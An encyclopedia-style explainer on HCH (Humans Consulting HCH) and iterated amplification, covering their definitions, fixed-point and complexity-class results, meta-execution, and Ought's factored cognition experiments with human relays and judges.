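# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH): a human who can consult copies of the same human

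## What HCH is and how it relates to iterated amplification

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as that person would if they could use the same machine. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the idea in January 2016 and offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment. HCH is also the theoretical end point of iterated amplification, a training method in which a human works on a question with copies of an AI model, and the model then learns to produce the joint answer by itself.

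### Considered judgment

Someone who has an afternoon to decide whether a city should build a tram line might well reach a different conclusion if they had centuries to read every study, follow every side question and check every step. The later conclusion seems better for a machine to act on, but nobody can observe it. It is also vaguely defined, because a person who lived through those centuries would forget things and change in ways unrelated to trams.

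In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay older than the name HCH, Christiano found a way to do without the thousand-year thinker. A person gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. They may use all their normal tools (programming, experiments, talking to friends) and an oracle that immediately returns their considered judgment about any other question Q′. That judgment is whatever they would have written at the end of the same few days if they had started from Q′.

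The definition refers to itself, so Christiano wrote it as an equation, J = R[J], where J is the oracle and R[J] is the question-answerer made up of the person plus J. In some sense R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person can call J as often as they like. If the two are equal, further reflection changes none of J's answers, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. Such a J is called a fixed point. Christiano capped questions and answers at one gigabyte each, which makes the number of possible questions finite. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one fixed point exists, provided J may answer at random. Randomness is needed because a person might ask the oracle the question they were given and then write the opposite, in which case the only stable answer to a yes-or-no question is a coin flip.

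Chess illustrates what a person can do with the oracle J. To find out whether white wins from some position, the person considers each of white's moves and asks J about the resulting position. They can recognize checkmates themselves. As long as they make sure the game cannot loop, their considered judgment about chess is perfect, even though no human plays perfect chess.

Christiano worried about the definition from the start. A four-year-old with the same oracle would still talk nonsense about political economy, and adults might be below a similar threshold without knowing it. He thought there was a good chance that adults are above it, since they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" He also described a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they were working on. A J that always returned the virus would also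 satisfy the equation.

### The definition of HCH

The post that gave the idea its present name, Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, dates from 29 January 2016, and he republished it on the forum LessWrong in 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested a recursive acronym. With H for the human, the definition is:

HCH(q) = H's answer to q, when H may call HCH on other questions.

This is the earlier equation with HCH in place of J. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. The original version is now called weak HCH because he later defined a stronger one in which the copies can hold continuing conversations.

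HCH can be pictured as a tree. H is at the top with the original question, and each call adds a branch to a fresh copy of H, which can add branches of its own. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes an infinite tree of humans in boxes who get their answers back instantly. The instant replies are part of the idealization, because if calls took real time, the hours available to the H at the top would limit the whole tree. Specifying an HCH therefore means choosing how much time each copy gets as well as which human to copy, because H with an hour per question and H with a week give two different HCHs.

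In the discussion under the post, Richard Kennaway asked Christiano whether the recursion ever stops. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that it depends on what H does. If H hands every question on unchanged, the tree goes down forever and nobody does any work. If H answers the easy questions directly and splits the hard ones into easier ones, each branch ends at a copy who needs no help, and each copy passes its answer back to the one who asked.

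The same condition also ensures that the definition picks out a single function. If every call is about a smaller question, in some ordering that has a bottom, then H alone determines the answers at the bottom, those determine the answers one level up, and so on. Only one function can then satisfy the equation. Without the condition, many functions may satisfy it. For the H who passes every question on unchanged, any function does. Christiano conceded this when the commenter cousin_it raised it, and added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out.

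### A worked example

The research organisation Ought uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. There, H is a worker who has 15 minutes per task and sees a workspace containing the question, the subquestions asked so far and the replies to them.

The H at the top might notice that 351 is 300 + 51 and ask two subquestions:

- What is 300 × 5019? The reply is 1,505,700.
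- What is 51 × 5019? The reply is 255,969.

H adds the two answers and returns 1,761,669. The copy computing 300 × 5019 may in turn ask another copy for 3 × 5019, get 15,057 and append two zeros. The copy computing 51 × 5019 may ask for 50 × 5019 and add 5019.

Each copy sees only a small part of the problem. The copy who works on 300 × 5019 does not know that anyone wants 351 × 5019 or that another copy is working on 51 × 5019, and does not remember what the H at the top was thinking. The H at the top sees the two answers but not the steps that led to them, so nothing in the workspace shows whether one is wrong. H can still check the result another way, for example by asking for 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19, which are 1,755,000 and 6,669 and add up to the same total. HCH has to rely on habits like this to be reliable, because no copy sees the whole tree.

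Multiplication splits cleanly, and everyone agrees on how to put the pieces back together. A question about trams offers neither comfort.

### Iterated amplification

Nobody can run HCH, which needs an unlimited supply of identical people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a way to train a model towards it. They call the model X and write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

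1. H takes a question and writes a subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of rounds H writes a final answer.
2. A second model learns to predict H's choices in these sessions, meaning which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. This spares the human, who would otherwise have to sit through every example.
3. The second model takes H's place and works through many more questions with copies of X.
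4. X learns to go straight from each question to the answer the team reached.

At first X answers at random and is no help, so H effectively works alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers next. As this repeats, the team of H and X stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from it.

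Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls the teamwork "amplification" and the imitation "distillation", and compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero used its network's predictions to guide a slow search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. The comparison fails in one way that matters for HCH, because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how H asks questions and combines the answers.

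The link to HCH appears when we assume that X imitates the team perfectly in every round. After round one, X answers as H would alone, so it can do 3 × 5019. After round two, it answers as H would with helpers like the round-one X, so it can do 300 × 5019. After round three, it can do 351 × 5019. After n rounds, X matches a tree of humans n levels deep. If training reaches a point where another round changes nothing, then X = Amplify^H(X), the defining equation of HCH, which means that X answers every question as H would with X to consult. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this pure-imitation form "imitative amplification" and says that reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

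Any real run stops far short of that, which has two consequences. First, the equation has many solutions, and the one the process drifts towards could depend on how the early models happened to make their predictions. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there would be a single fixed point if careful humans only ever asked strictly simpler subquestions, but real humans may not always manage this, and real training only goes to finite depth. Second, the tree exists only while the team is producing training data. Christiano and colleagues expected X to reach its answers by a quite different route, perhaps by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, and Zhu lists the belief that the trained agent itself thinks like an HCH among the common misunderstandings. HCH describes the answers that training aims at, but not how the model finds them or whether it would keep giving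 them in situations unlike its training.

### Versions that someone could build

Christiano's 2016 post also defines three variants that start from a learning system someone might actually have:

- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCH, for a reinforcement learner (a system that learns to get high scores), is the output the learner produces when it tries to maximize the rating of a human who can consult max-HCH.
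- Market HCH is a prediction market's estimate of what a human would say after consulting market HCH.

Christiano warned that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. In HCHᴾ, P is used at every point of the tree, and each time it predicts only what one human would say after reading replies from a fallible machine. If P gets 51 × 5019 wrong, the human at the top will add up the wrong numbers, so a perfect prediction of that human will be a wrong total. If P were predicting HCH itself, its target would be the ideal tree's answer, and it could use any information it has to predict that answer. Christiano therefore expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions. But HCHᴾ is much easier to implement, because one can put a real human in front of the machine, see what they say and correct P, whereas no one will ever see the ideal tree's answer.

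An earlier wording of the post, preserved on the website Arbital, makes the same distinction for reinforcement learners. Christiano thought a learner that maximized the score HCH would give was much more likely to choose good actions than max-HCH. But no one can tell the learner what that score is, so it can't be trained conventionally.

Even the easier versions need the right training questions. In the considered-judgment essay, the machine answers 99% of questions by prediction alone, and in the other 1% of cases a human works through a training question to supply data. Christiano noticed that if the training questions are random strings, nearly all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every meaningful question. He proposed having the predictor guess which questions were likely to come up in use, and training on those. The 2018 paper similarly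 requires the training questions to cover all the subquestions H will ask as well as the questions people care about.

Christiano hoped that each of the three variants might be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside it, and that it might be aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, at least if the human is "suitably prudent and wise".

No variant can be more capable than the underlying system, because its final answer is itself one of that system's outputs. He did not know whether a variant could match the system, but his intuition was that max-HCH probably can and the other two probably can't. The Arbital wording had only called those two "much dicier". A likely reason is that a system that predicts human answers has no use for skills the human lacks, while one that learns to get high ratings can use any skill whose results the human can recognize. All of this also depends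 on H's ability to break questions up usefully. Ten years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposals for overseeing AI systems and treats which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

Christiano doubted the second hope because it is in tension with the first. An H who refuses to act on any argument they cannot check line by line is harder to mislead, but gets less done than one who accepts whatever looks convincing. The more trusting H, however, may also accept answers that the learner found because they were convincing. Christiano left open whether a prudent human could satisfy both hopes. His phrasing of the second hope is also slightly circular, since he proposed measuring alignment by, for example, HCH's own evaluation, which makes sense only to someone who already accepts HCH as an account of good judgment.

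### Three ways to read HCH

People who argue about HCH often expect different things from it. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi (2021) rejects the reading of HCH as an explanation of a natural phenomenon, because there are no recorded enlightened judgments to test it against, and proposes three other readings.

HCH can be a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to capture in a clean form what people mean by enlightened judgment. It should then match people's intuitions, such as that good judgment draws on many perspectives and does not change without new information. One tests HCH by looking for cases where it conflicts with these intuitions, and a single persuasive case seriously weakens it.

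HCH can also be treated as an intermediate alignment scheme. Shimi contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines a person's true wishes as the ones they would hold after learning every relevant fact, thinking for long enough and getting to know their own biases well enough to correct them. That definition sets a target without indicating how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure that a training method can try to approximate. The questions are how close the approximation can get and whether the result is competitive, meaning about as capable for its cost as systems trained with no regard to alignment. This reading assumes that HCH is worth approximating, so even a completely successful experiment on splitting up tasks would not settle the philosophical question of whether it is.

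On the third reading, HCH is a model of computation, like a Turing machine, and the questions are which problems it can solve and what resources it needs. No one can formally define "reasonable" or "cooperative", so theorists replace the human, H, with a Turing machine or with an oracle that has stated properties. Shimi jokes that this makes the subject OCO, "Oracles Consulting OCO". Abram Demski's work takes this approach, treating HCH as a kind of probabilistic machine with access to an oracle about itself. Demski found no reason to expect HCH to have, by default, certain guarantees of rationality that logical induction, a rival formalism, has. He wondered whether assumptions about the human could supply them.

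## Weak HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution

For some versions of H, the equation that defines HCH doesn't determine what HCH answers, so one has to check that it does before asking what HCH can compute.

### Whether HCH has exactly one answer

If H passes every question on unchanged, the equation has too many solutions. It has none if H always contradicts the machine, unless the machine may answer at random. More realistic worries lie between these extremes. In the discussion under the original post, cousin_it imagined an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. A copy who hears this from a trusted source might well repeat it, and that answer would then satisfy the equation. Christiano wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer" in such cases.

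H can avoid such self-supporting answers by asking only simpler questions. To help with this, Vaniver suggested that each question carry a count of how often H has already subdivided it, or the full chain of questions above it. A copy could then notice that A depends on B, B on C and C on A, and report that they made no progress.

Ought limits the recursion with a budget, writing f(x, n) for the answer to task x when the whole tree may call H at most n times. H decides how much of the remaining budget to give each subquestion and gets back whatever the copy doesn't use. Budgets shrink at each level, so every branch ends even if H is careless, and each n gives exactly one answer to x.

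The answers need not settle as n grows, though. Suppose the H who always contradicts the machine says "yes" when no calls are left. With one call left, H hears "yes" and says "no". With two, H hears "no" and says "yes", and the answer keeps alternating as n grows. Ought wants a stronger guarantee than a budget alone can provide, namely that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality.

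Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device, handle the contradictory H differently. In *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, a typical query asks whether a machine, run on this same oracle, produces a given output with probability at least p. When the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose H asks whether H will say "yes" with probability at least one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle flips a coin, H says "yes" exactly half the time, which is when the oracle is allowed to answer at random, so there is no contradiction. The proof that such oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. According to *Bounded Oracle Induction*, Brouwer's theorem, which Christiano used for considered judgment, is a special case of Kakutani's. Neither theorem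 makes the solution unique, so the H who passes everything on is as much of a problem as before.

Abram Demski modeled HCH with a bounded version of these oracles. An unbounded one is too strong, because a person could ask it for the output of any computation and would in effect know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The bounded version limits how long each machine runs and the size of the tree of calls, much as HCH limits H's time and budget. One can write HCH as a bounded oracle machine that simulates H and calls only further simulations of H. Conversely, the copies in an HCH can carry out the steps of any bounded oracle machine by hand.

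This puts HCH in the same framework as logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and revising them as computation goes on. Logical induction works like a market in which many simple programs bet on the claims, and programs that bet well gain influence. No efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the market without limit, and the method provably treats its later probabilities as more reliable than its current ones.

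HCH doesn't inherit these guarantees, because they come from revising beliefs over time, and HCH amplifies a fixed person at a fixed moment. The whole tree of calls, however large, corresponds to one day of trading. If H overrates vivid anecdotes, every copy does too, and no step in the definition corrects it. H could run a market of strategies by hand, but the definition doesn't require it. *Epistemology of HCH* reports that Demski hoped the gap might be filled by assuming that people who deliberate will eventually notice and repair any efficiently computable Dutch book, which is a set of bets that H would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. This is a strong assumption to make about someone who has only an hour to think.

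### Weak HCH and the limit on what copies can pass on

In weak HCH, each consultation consists of one plain-text question and one plain-text answer. Zhu argues in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that even weak HCH could reproduce the cognitive labor of an economy the size of the United States. A copy can write up partial progress and ask another copy to continue, so a chain of copies can imitate one person thinking for a long time. Several chains can imitate a team, and larger groups of chains can imitate a corporation.

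The weak point is the write-up, because everything a chain has learned has to fit into a note that the next copy can read in the time available, say 15 minutes. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. A computer can do this easily, but the question is too long for the H at the top to read.

Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a short label that stands for a piece of data of any size, and H can either open it or pass it on unopened. With pointers, H can sort the list like this:

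1. H reads "Sort the list #1" and asks a copy to deal #1 into two equal lists, which come back as #2 and #3.
2. H asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3, and gets back #4 and #5. These copies work the same way, down to lists with a single item.
3. H asks a copy to merge #4 and #5, and returns the result.

The copy doing the merging looks only at the first item of each list. They put the smaller one first, ask another copy to merge what remains, and attach the pointer that copy returns. No copy reads more than a couple of items, although the last merge alone may require a million copies. Ought handles a book the same way, as a few sentences followed by a pointer to the rest.

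### Strong HCH: conversations with saved copies

Strong HCH also lets H continue a conversation with a copy. In Ought's version, H first creates a copy who has seen nothing yet, and H receives a pointer to it, @1. When H sends a message to @1, H gets a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the copy as it is after the exchange. H can then continue the conversation by messaging @2, or start over by messaging @1, which still points to the copy with no memory of the exchange.

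For the question about building a tram line, H could have a copy study the noise measurements and then ask it five questions, each starting from the state it was in after studying them, so that no answer influences the next. H can also include the pointer to this copy in a message to someone else, who can then consult the copy in that same state.

Ought can't save a real person's mental state, so it saves the written workspace instead and gives it to a different worker for each message. This loses whatever the original worker had in mind but hadn't written down.

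In Christiano's design H has four operations:

- open a pointer and look at what is behind it;
- create a fresh copy;
- send a copy a message, which may contain pointers, and read the reply;
- finish by writing a reply, which goes to whoever asked.

The top copy starts with a budget of, for example, a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation, and the sender also gives the recipient part of their remaining budget with each message. A copy who runs out has to reply at once, but may reply with an error message to explain what went wrong and ask for a larger budget.

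None of the operations changes anything that already exists. Sorting #1 produces a new list and leaves #1 as it was, and a conversation produces a new version of the copy while the old one remains available. Under this rule, H only has to return whatever is most helpful to whoever asked. If H could overwrite #1, H would need to know who else in the tree was relying on it and what they expected it to contain, and no copy sees enough of the tree to know that. Zhu's FAQ describes strong HCH a little differently, as copies who read and write a shared memory. Copies can get the same effect without overwriting if each passes on a pointer to an updated version of the memory.

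Under this rule, a copy cannot correct its reply after sending it, so a careless answer low in the tree can spoil everything above it. Ought considered keeping workspaces open so that later workers could improve them, with each change marking dependent workspaces as out of date. This would require choosing which open workspace to work on next, and Ought had no settled way to do that. It also considered a command that turns the whole tree into data for H to inspect through pointers. But that only helps if copies who each see a fragment can reason well about a huge computation, which may be as hard as the original problem.

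How much the additions matter depends on how much the copies need to learn. Cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels of copies, each with one day and ten calls. Christiano guessed something "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people aren't so optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Zhu raised the same difficulty with an H who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. He thought weak HCH would struggle, while in strong HCH the knowledge could build up in the memory, with the humans working on it like ants in a colony. He said he was still confused about the details.

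### Meta-execution

Meta-execution uses the same operations as strong HCH, but H answers a different question. In strong HCH, H reads "What is 351 × 5019?" and decides to ask for 300 × 5019. In meta-execution, a tree of copies makes that decision. The H at the top of the tree reads something like "What should an agent in situation #1 do next?", where #1 refers to the situation containing the multiplication. Without seeing any digits, H might ask a copy what kind of task #1 contains, learn that it is a multiplication, ask for a subquestion that would simplify it, receive #2, and reply "ask #2".

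Someone further down the tree does look at digits, but may see only one. In Ought's illustration, the hidden question "starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", its first word starts with letter #4, and letter #4 is "R".

The system also has to convert the reply into something it can carry out. It can ask for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the string, and identify each character through questions such as "Is the number zero?" and "Is it even or odd?" The lowest-level questions all have yes-or-no answers.

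The extra level multiplies the work H has to do. If a task takes a thousand decisions and each decision takes a tree of a thousand steps, H acts a million times. The extra level also can't make more problems solvable, because recursion with pointers is already computationally universal, meaning it can run any program.

The intended gain is security. Donovan asked in *What does "meta-execution without indirection" look like?* whether HCH with pointers mainly provides the capability and indirection mainly provides the security. That division fits Ought's account. If reading a text would make H malfunction, copies who each see a fragment may be able to analyze it without anyone reading the whole. Christiano hoped this would make damaging inputs much harder to find, so that repeated rounds could make them too rare to matter. For now, the security argument depends on fragments probably being unable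 to make a person malfunction, whereas the universality of pointers can be proved.

### What each version can compute

Hubinger analyzed capability in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He modeled H as a polynomial-time machine, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H can consult the model M during training, and M can be arbitrarily powerful.

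Training penalizes M by the negative logarithm of the probability M assigns to H's answer. The penalty is zero only if M gives H's answer with certainty on every question, so that M(q) = H(q, M), which is the equation for HCH. A method "accesses" a class of yes-or-no problems if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes any perfectly trained M answer correctly. H doesn't need to be able to check the answer.

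In all the proofs, H imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a reading head along a tape of cells and changes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules.

In the original proof for weak HCH, each question contains the machine's state and its entire tape. H carries out one step and asks M about the new state and tape. The last copy in the chain sees the machine accept or reject, and the copies pass that answer back to the first. Every copy has to write out the whole tape, so the method covers problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, the class PSPACE.

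A commenter then noticed that no copy needs the whole tape. H can ask "What is in cell c at time t?" and "Was the head at cell c at time t?" The answer to either follows from a handful of such questions about time t − 1, and at time 0 H can read it off the input. If the machine runs for 2^100 steps, its tape might be too long for anyone to write down, but t has at most 31 digits. To get the machine's answer, H works out a time by which it must have stopped and asks what state it is in then. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE.

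Hubinger's own version, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, locates cells by their distance j from the head. For the cell the head has just left, one of its rules mistakenly returns the old symbol instead of the one just written. H can get the right symbol from the machine's table of rules, so the result still holds.

In strong HCH, H can simulate a Turing machine by storing its tape as two linked lists, one running left from the head and one running right. Each question contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head and a pointer to each list. To move right, H adds the newly written symbol to the front of the left-hand list and opens the first item of the right-hand list. This takes the same small effort however long the tape is, so H can follow any machine that eventually stops. The class of problems that strong HCH can decide is therefore R, which contains every problem that some program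 can decide.

| Class | Problems it contains | Methods proved to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitation of H alone |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate, in which two AI models argue before a judge |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | weak HCH |
| NEXP | "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
| R | solvable by some program that always stops | strong HCH |

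The machine must stop because otherwise the uniqueness problem returns. If it runs forever, the chain of questions never reaches a copy who can answer directly, so M can output "accept" at every step or "reject" at every step and still satisfy the equation.

Hubinger presented all of these as lower bounds, so a method may be stronger than the class listed in its row, as the revision from PSPACE to EXP showed. For weak HCH, a counting argument suggests that EXP is also the upper bound, provided that subquestions always get simpler and every copy works within a length limit set by the original question. There are only exponentially many questions within that limit, and a computer could answer them all in exponential time. Without the limit, the tape could grow from one question to the next, and pointers would add no computational power.

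### What the results mean for real systems

Nobody has the program for a real H, as they would for a polynomial-time machine. We can ask a person for a judgment but can't inspect the computation behind it, so the person is more like an oracle. This makes computations that rely on H harder to check. Under the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But the proof rewrites the problem as algebra and tests it at random points, and a person's judgment can't be rewritten as algebra. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem is false once computations may call a black box, and recovers efficient checking by making two provers compete.

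Hubinger's proofs for HCH should still hold after the change, because they only involve following a computation step by step. If a step requires a human judgment, the copy handling it can provide one, as long as the question is short enough to read. But the change removes the hope of using the theorem to check a single powerful model's output when the question depends on human judgment.

Another commenter concluded from the table that the arguments for HCH's safety establish nothing about any system that could exist. Those arguments are about a perfectly trained HCH, which would solve problems outside P. In practice nobody can build a machine that does this, so nobody can build a perfectly trained HCH.

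Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that "polynomial time" was only an analogy for what a human can do. Without the analogy, the commenter's premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't solve, which is much less plausible. Shah added that the analogy fits badly if taken literally, since he can solve small cases of satisfiability, a standard hard problem, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of the problem, whereas people run out of time at some particular size.

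He still found the proofs useful, as a convergence proof is useful for a learning algorithm. The assumptions never hold exactly, but he would trust an algorithm more if it was based on one that works under ideal conditions. He found the HCH proofs less convincing than the one for debate because he didn't expect real systems to work by simulating Turing machines, whereas debate is supposed to work in practice roughly by narrowing down a disagreement.

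Shah's reply addresses only the capability half of the objection. Hubinger largely accepted the safety half, which is that arguments about perfect training don't automatically carry over to real models, so one needs guarantees that hold when training is imperfect. Research on debate has since moved toward such guarantees. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes how the original guarantee assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and how later work extended similar guarantees to more realistic debaters. The 2020 proofs for HCH still assume an unlimited model.

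They also assume that somebody has already written the program. H follows a table of rules that solves the problem, and HCH provides the time and memory to run it. Nobody has such a table for deciding whether a city should build a tram line, so H has to find the subquestions as well as answer them.

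## Can many small pieces of thinking solve a large problem?

The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that H can find such subquestions for most problems people care about. In Ought's loose wording, people can solve complex cognitive tasks by splitting them into self-contained parts, and splitting those parts again until each one is easy. A part is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what the larger task is. A hard physics problem would have to split into parts that people can do without knowing they are doing physics. Ordinary teams don't work like this. People designing an electric car divide up the battery and the steering, but they all know they are designing a car.

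HCH's competitiveness depends on the hypothesis because each H has so little time. The sessions are short because it is far easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. But if many short sessions can't replace long thought, HCH will be weaker than systems trained in other ways, and developers will have a strong incentive to use those systems whether or not they are aligned.

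Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model need not work together efficiently for training to start. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the team. But for HCH, the limit of this training, to be impressive, the gains have to continue round after round. If they stop at some level of difficulty, HCH can't solve harder problems, however many copies it has.

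### Three million years of work, one day at a time

Christiano guesses that a ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, which is about the most concrete claim the optimistic view offers. The tree would contain three million years of work, so a lack of labor is not the obstacle.

Nine-tenths of the people in the tree are at the bottom, where they work for one day with nobody to ask. Everyone above them has a day to understand a question, write up to ten questions of their own and make sense of the replies. Nobody has more than a day to learn anything, which was cousin_it's objection about calculus. Cousin_it also asked Christiano to describe typical days at different levels, and got no reply in that discussion. It is easy to imagine a day spent working an exercise or checking a line of algebra. It is harder to imagine the day of the person who first suggests that gravity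 is the curvature of spacetime, because that person would have to find the idea sensible after only a few hours of learning about gravity and geometry.

### Toy tasks that come with a way to split them

The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues tested the amplification loop on five puzzles for which a short program could play H. In one of them, the model X sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. For 37 shuffles the program proceeds like this:

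1. It asks X where the item ends up after 18 shuffles.
2. It asks X where an item starting from that place ends up after another 18.
3. It looks up the effect of one more shuffle.

Only the lookup in the last step is guaranteed to be correct. X has to learn everything else from answers that the program and X produced together.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed far less supervision. Depending on the task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct examples.

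In the shortest-path task, the program finds the first step on the route from x to y by passing that same question to X, comparing the reply with another candidate, and keeping whichever seems better. This breaks the rule that subquestions should get simpler, a rule that guarantees HCH a single answer. The method seems to work anyway because the program never simply repeats X's reply, and each comparison is a chance to reject a bad answer.

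These experiments show that the loop can build skill without an outside score once somebody supplies the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The paper's appendix does sketch how H might compare two designs for a public transit system. H asks about usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then splits cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. "Identify comparable projects and estimate their costs" looks like a task one could give to a stranger, but "Identify social consequences of the transit system" is nearly as open-ended as the original question.

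### Programming in relay

Ought tested the hypothesis from September to November 2018 by having programmers attempt puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed their notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four.

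The score is poor, but little work also went into each problem. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. Ought expected a single player to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the average problem got roughly as much time as one person working alone would have spent on it.

In the longest chain, forty-one people worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, and their program still had a mistake in one line of code at the end. By then the program was so complicated that a newcomer could hardly find the mistake in ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, a few of which took the whole ten minutes to read. That player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

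Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone. The relay also wasn't much like HCH, because work passed down a line instead of branching, every player could see the whole problem, and nobody had practiced. Ought didn't compare a chain of ten-minute players with one ten-minute player, which is the comparison that matters for amplification. The four successes are also hard to interpret. Rohin Shah had predicted that a fifth player might ignore the first four and just work out the answer, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth later heard from a participant that something like this usually happened.

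### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to split up tasks (factored generation) and began asking them to split up the checking of answers (factored evaluation). A participant would decide which of two proposed answers was better, instead of, say, listing all the nouns in a sentence. Ought gave several reasons for the change. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to recreate that ability by combining small pieces of work. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation also needed enormous trees of subtasks for any task complex enough to be interesting. Finally, a model that can't imitate a demonstration exactly needs a way to tell which imperfect attempts are better, and evaluation provides one.

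In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead the judge, though nobody could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer.

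Ought didn't get this to work reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a decision at the top. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found were specific to the game's rules and to music reviews. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, giving the same subtask to several people, and having its own staff design the strategies.

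Ideal HCH has time to finish its trees, so an unfinished tree doesn't show that it would get the answer wrong. The malicious expert also made the game harder than HCH, where every copy is trying to help. But the trees do show how quickly the work grows when careful people ask for everything they want to know, which makes it expensive for anyone who has to pay them.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

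The next experiment, which Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, was smaller and easier to score. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a short argument for the claim whether or not it was true. A depth-1 argument supported the claim directly with quotations, while a depth-2 argument supported it with subclaims, each backed by quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

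The analysis covers 49 argument trees and 2,722 judgments, of which 1,552 concern the depth-2 versions. With no argument to look at, judges did no better than chance. For depth 2, the result depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgments about each step:

| Judgment used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (roughly the lowest) | above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
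| 1st percentile | above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| median | above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. The high precision in the top row comes from only eleven accepted claims, ten of them true. The method rejected the other fourteen true claims. Rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of 0.51, since 25 of the 49 claims were false. Ought also chose the settings in that row after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%.

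The comparison between depths matters most for HCH, because the idea is that more levels help. Depth 1, with its own best settings, reached a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65. The difference between this and depth 2 is only a couple of trees, and Ought didn't claim that the difference was real. Ought's staff had written the claims knowing what the experiment was for, and had picked ones that suited depth-2 arguments.

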